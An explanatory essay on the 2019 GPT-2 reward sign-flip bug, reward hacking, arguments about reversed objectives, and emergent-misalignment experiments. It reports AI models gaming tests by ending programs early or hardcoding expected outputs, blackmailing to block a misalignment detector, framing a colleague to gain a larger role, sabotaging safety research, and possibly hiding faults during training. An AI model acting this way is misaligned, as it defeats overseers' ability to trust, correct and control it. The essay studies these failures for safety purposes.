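The 2019 bug ruined one OpenAI training run of a model that wrote fiction. The harm a similar mistake could do in a more capable system depends partly on what kind of failure the bug was, and people who have retold the story disagree about that.

### Bug or misalignment?

The Rational Animations video *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* calls the episode outer misalignment, AI safety researchers' term for training that rewards something other than what the designers want. A participant in a 2020 LessWrong discussion called it just an ordinary bug.

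Both labels can be right, because "the objective" can mean the one in the running program or the one the researchers had designed. The running program had a terrible objective, which makes this outer misalignment, but it had that objective because a programming error kept it from using the researchers' design, which was fine.

It is more useful to ask where between the researchers' wishes and the model's behavior the fault lay. The 2019 project had faults in three different places:

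| Where the fault lies | Example from 2019 | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| People's judgments don't match what the designers want | Labelers preferred summaries that copied the source | Clearer instructions and more contact with labelers |
| The scoring model gives high scores to bad text | A classifier rated strings of repeated words as positive | A KL penalty or a better scoring model |
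| The code computes something other than the designed reward | The sign flip | Tests of the program |
| The system learns something other than what training rewards | None reported | Tests in situations unlike training |

Unlike most reward hacking, the sign flip did not involve a loophole in the scoring. In one case of reward hacking from 2016, an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect bonus points and ignored the finish line.

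The distinction affects which remedy makes sense. Perfect labeling instructions wouldn't have prevented the flip, and a more accurate reward model could have made the result worse, since it would have better predicted what people dislike. The summarization models would still have copied even if the code had been perfect.

Whether the bug is classed as reward hacking or a coding error also affects what to expect from stronger systems. A more capable system finds more loopholes in a flawed reward, so reward hacking can get worse without anyone making a new mistake. Greater capability doesn't make a programmer more likely to flip a sign, but it changes what happens after the sign is flipped.

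### The argument for worry

In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, the 2020 LessWrong thread that helped spread the story, Anirandis worried about an outcome worse than extinction. An AI with some arbitrary goal might kill people because they were in the way, but it would have no reason to make them suffer. An AI built to serve people would need a detailed picture of what they value, and if one sign changed, it would use that picture to bring about the opposite. On this argument, a sign flip could do more harm as developers get closer to building an AI that serves people well.

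One participant replied that almost everything else would have to go right. The AI would need a correct description of human welfare and be good at optimizing, with only the sign wrong. The participant's naive estimate of the probability was near zero. Anirandis asked whether this wasn't exactly what had happened with GPT-2. The answer was that GPT-2 was far from perfect and its output was nowhere near the worst possible.

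Anirandis's argument was stronger than the reply on one point. Developers work hard to get the parts of a system right, whereas the reply treats the working parts as a string of coincidences. At OpenAI, the fluent model, the labels and the training loop were presumably already in place when the sign changed. Once a team has a working system, an error that reverses one sign and leaves the rest intact is not extraordinary.

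The reply is stronger on the description of human welfare, which the 2019 reward model barely captured. A reversed reward also contains only as much information about bad outcomes as the original, and developers mostly collect data about good ones. In 2019, most of the reward model's information about the worst outcomes seems to have come from one blunt rule about explicit text. A system trained to recognize many kinds of harm would have much more information to act on if its reward were reversed.

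### When a reversed reward teaches almost nothing

Some rewards contain no information about degrees of badness. Suppose a program gives an answer to a mathematics problem 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

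Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Reversing the reward swaps these signs, and the model learns to get problems wrong. But once all eight answers are wrong, they have the same reward, so every numerator is zero. (Programs usually add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Training on that problem then stops changing the model. A subtle error, a blank answer and a string of nonsense all get the same reversed reward, so training doesn't favour the most harmful wrong answer.

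If the same mistake reversed a reward for correct mathematical answers, the model would fail at mathematics, and its developers would soon notice. The 2019 reward was more dangerous in one way, because it gave each text its own score. However bad the policy's output became, some texts still scored lower than others, so the reversed reward kept pushing the policy toward them.

### Would the system fail before it did any harm?

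The most reassuring estimate in the 2020 discussion was that an AI trained from scratch on the negative of its intended objective had less than a one in a million chance of killing everyone before anybody noticed a problem. The participant who gave this estimate expected such a system to learn nothing at all, as had happened the many times they had made this mistake themselves.

The participant was less confident about an AI that already knew a great deal about the world before its developers gave it a goal, written as a program that it would take literally. They thought a sign error could be dangerous in such an AI but seriously doubted that anyone would build one this way. If someone did, they said, people should worry about specifying any goal correctly, because a flipped sign would be just one way to fail.

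GPT-2 fell between these two cases. It could write fluent English before training with the reversed reward began, so it didn't have to learn a skill from a signal that discouraged success. But it also had no explicit goal to interpret. Training gradually changed its behavior according to which of its own samples scored well.

Developers still usually train a language model on a large body of text before they apply reinforcement learning, so the argument that a reversed system would never learn anything offers little reassurance about current models. The gradual change in behavior is more reassuring, because bad samples appear before the change is complete.

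Another participant expected people to turn a faulty system off before it learned to stop them. Someone who found this persuasive still listed ways the argument could fail: the AI might learn faster than expected, the people in charge might be grossly negligent, or training might skip the stage at which a misaligned system is too incompetent to be dangerous. GPT-2 had already skipped that stage for writing, though it could only write prose.

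### Could a reversed system hide the fault?

Anirandis also asked whether a sign-flipped AI could behave well during training and turn on people after release. Someone replied that the skills needed for deception take time to learn, so the fault would show first. Anirandis later recalled asking the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah the same question, and thought Shah was probably right that such an error would survive training only if the system was already smart enough to think about hiding it.

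Models now have much more general ability when reinforcement learning begins than GPT-2 had, so this condition is easier to meet. But a system also needs a motive to hide, and at the start of a faulty run it still has its earlier habits and no reversed goal to protect.

The reversed reward would also discourage concealment. If the system behaved well during training to look harmless, it would score badly, and training would make it less likely to do so again. It could hide without this penalty only where its behavior didn't affect the reward, such as in a separate safety test that it recognized as a test. Developers who read samples from the training run itself would therefore be harder to fool.

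These arguments are weaker for a system that keeps learning after release. Anirandis came to worry more about this case and credited the writer Gwern with an example in which a programmer changes the meaning of a database setting without updating every program that reads it. A system that learns continuously then starts to make its target metric as bad as possible. This can happen even if the model was fine when the developers tested it.

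### How much protection do several checks give?

A participant in a related discussion argued that organizations with careful programmers, automated tests and sanity checks still have disasters because all the safeguards occasionally fail together. Anirandis replied that a system doing the complete opposite of its job should be easier to catch than one with a subtle fault.

Extra checks help less when they can fail for the same reason. If four checks each miss one sign flip in ten and fail independently, all four will miss the same flip once in 10,000 times. But if all four use a score that the bug has already reversed, they will all miss it, and the extra three add nothing. Reading samples is a useful extra check because it doesn't depend on the reward's sign.

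In another reply in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a participant argued that a sign might flip in one part of a system, but the result could take control only if nobody had any checks on the process. They also doubted that anyone would train a single neural network to run the world, and expected many interlocking systems. Having many systems would help if they were built separately, but copies of one trained model, or models trained by the same faulty program, would share the fault.

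### What the probabilities were worth

The participants disagreed more in their estimates than in their arguments. One thought their estimate before the discussion would have been about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and that the replies had lowered it by a factor of ten. Another thought even 1 in a million was probably too high for an outcome so bad.

The person who gave the one-in-a-million figure resisted that conclusion. They had no evidence for the figure and had stopped there because they distrusted smaller numbers. They compared acting on it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger claims godlike powers and threatens enormous harm unless you hand over a few dollars. They would also give the stranger's claim a probability of about one in a million, but they still wouldn't pay. Another participant objected that the mugger is a bad comparison because refusing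 to reward threats is sensible in itself, and a software bug involves no threat.

The GPT-2 bug should change some parts of such an estimate much more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires three things: a sign flip gets into a training run (1 in 10), the system stays competent and pursues something harmful (1 in 10), and nobody stops it in time (1 in 1,000). Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000. Someone impressed by the 2019 bug might raise each of the first two chances to 1 in 2, making the total 1 in 4,000.

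That is 25 times higher, but the total still depends mostly on whether people would stop the system in time. The episode provides little evidence about that, because the researchers had much less reason to watch their run closely than the developers of a dangerous system would.

Despite these differences, nobody in the discussion argued against checking for sign errors. One participant thought an extra hour of reading the code could have prevented OpenAI's bug. Participants disagreed about whether to campaign on the issue. The one with the lowest estimate thought a campaign would do more harm than good even if the risk were 1 in 30,000, fearing that machine learning researchers would conclude that people worried about AI risk were crazy.

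### Rewards designed to survive a reversal

A developer could also try to choose a reward that would not cause great harm if its sign were flipped. Anirandis discussed two proposals of this kind.

One proposed safeguard came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Developers would make the AI dislike something harmless even more than torture, though not enough to spend all its effort preventing it. If the whole objective changed sign, the AI would mostly pursue the harmless thing. Anirandis saw that this could fail if only part of the objective changed sign. Write the objective as U = V + W, where V represents human values and W the dislike of the harmless thing. The safeguard works if U becomes −U. If only V changes sign, the AI pursues −V + W, so it still avoids the harmless thing and is not diverted from doing harm.

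The 2019 bug was in effect a partial reversal of this kind, since the KL penalty still worked as intended. A decoy wouldn't have protected OpenAI if the bug had left it unreversed.

The other proposal came from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety. Let U be a measure of how good an outcome is, from 0 to 1, and let X be a trivial feature that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1. The AI's objective is the product XU. Suppose it can bring about a good outcome with U = 0.9 or a bad one with U = 0.1:

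| Outcome and choice of X | XU | −XU |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome, X = 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Good outcome, X = −1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bad outcome, X = 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Bad outcome, X = −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

With either sign, the AI does best by choosing the good outcome and changing only X. The design also works if the error reverses U alone, since X times −U equals −XU.

On the sentiment task, X could have been a marker word at the start of each continuation. If the scores had been rescaled to between 0 and 1, a reversed reward should have produced happy prose with the wrong marker, and the marker would also have revealed the bug to the researchers. The policy would still have had to learn this solution during training, and it could have settled on something worse first.

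The design can't protect against every reversal. If a programmer confuses a scale on which 1 is best with one on which 1 is worst, the program uses 1 − U instead of U. The bad outcome then scores 0.9 and the good one 0.1, so the AI chooses the bad outcome whatever it does with X. An error in one part of U could do similar damage.

### A deliberate reversal in drug discovery

In 2022, researchers reported that a company had reversed part of the objective of its drug-discovery software, so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The company did this deliberately, to see how serious the security risk was. Within six hours, the software had proposed a known chemical weapon and many other molecules that it predicted would be more deadly. These were computer predictions, and getting them took more than changing a sign, because the researchers also used their own expertise to direct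 the search. The test supports one premise of the 2020 argument, that knowledge collected to avoid harm can also be used to find it. It isn't evidence of how likely an accident is, because the people involved wanted this result and were watching for it.

### Bad behavior that spreads beyond the training task

More recent experiments suggest another way a faulty reward could matter more now than in 2019. In 2025, Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Filan (2025), who interviewed Evans about the work, describes the models as "acting comically evil in response to innocuous questions". Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

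The same thing can happen with reinforcement learning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the open language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. An honest solution would generally fail, but the model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Its instructions hinted at these tricks.

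Training took only 24 steps, and the models that learned to cheat were doing so almost every time by the end. Jose and Stastny then tested them in situations unrelated to programming:

- An automated auditor put the model through 101 scenarios designed to bring out misbehavior, and a judge scored the results on eight measures.
- In an office scenario, the model could use blackmail to prevent the introduction of a system that would detect misaligned AI.
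- In a trading firm, the model could frame a human colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's own role.

Misbehavior in these tests rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to. The researchers also trained models on a version of the problems without the loopholes, and misbehavior didn't rise in those models either. Reinforcement learning on programming problems is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise by itself.

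The instructions given during training also mattered. In some runs, the researchers told the model that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating was acceptable in this case. Those models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that hadn't. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. It may not work everywhere, since another group found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

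Jose and Stastny tested whether they could teach the same lesson in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke favorably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than in the runs with neither the documents nor the special instruction. Its combined scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in the four runs with the documents, and between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs with neither.

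The researchers report a p-value of 0.008 for this difference. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and 1 in 126 is about 0.008, so this is the smallest value a one-sided version of their test could give. The separation is clear, but it comes from nine runs of one model. The scenarios were artificial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge. The documents had also made the tested model somewhat more willing to misbehave in the blackmail scenario before it learned to cheat.

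Some evidence comes from a more realistic setting. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a model that Anthropic had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks. When Anthropic used it to help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

### How this differs from a flipped sign

In these experiments, the reward had the sign the researchers intended. They rewarded passing the tests, and the model found a way to pass without solving the problem. The researchers had set up this reward hacking on purpose.

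A larger difference is how the bad behavior spread. The reversed reward in 2019 favored explicit text directly, so the policy didn't have to generalize from one kind of misconduct to another. Jose and Stastny never rewarded blackmail or framing a colleague. Their models apparently connected cheating with bad conduct more broadly, which would explain why telling them that cheating was acceptable could reduce the effect. The same instruction wouldn't have fixed OpenAI's run, because explicit text would still have earned the highest reward.

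Evans says researchers can find something like a knob inside a model that makes it more or less evil, and that some models adopted what they called a "bad boy persona". He told 80,000 Hours that evil has many sides and that a smart model can act it out in many sophisticated ways. This is close to Anirandis's fear that a system could use its understanding of good behavior to work out how to behave badly. GPT-2's fine-tuning drew on a much narrower idea of bad behavior.

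If a flipped sign can set off the same kind of spread, a small reversal may deserve more attention than a complete one. Suppose a company trains a model on 50 kinds of task in equal amounts, and a bug reverses the reward on one of them. If the model's success rate on that task falls from 60% to zero, its overall average falls by only 1.2 percentage points, which ordinary progress on the other tasks could hide. The model would still be competent overall, but it would have been trained to fail at one kind of task. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of such training would spread to other tasks.
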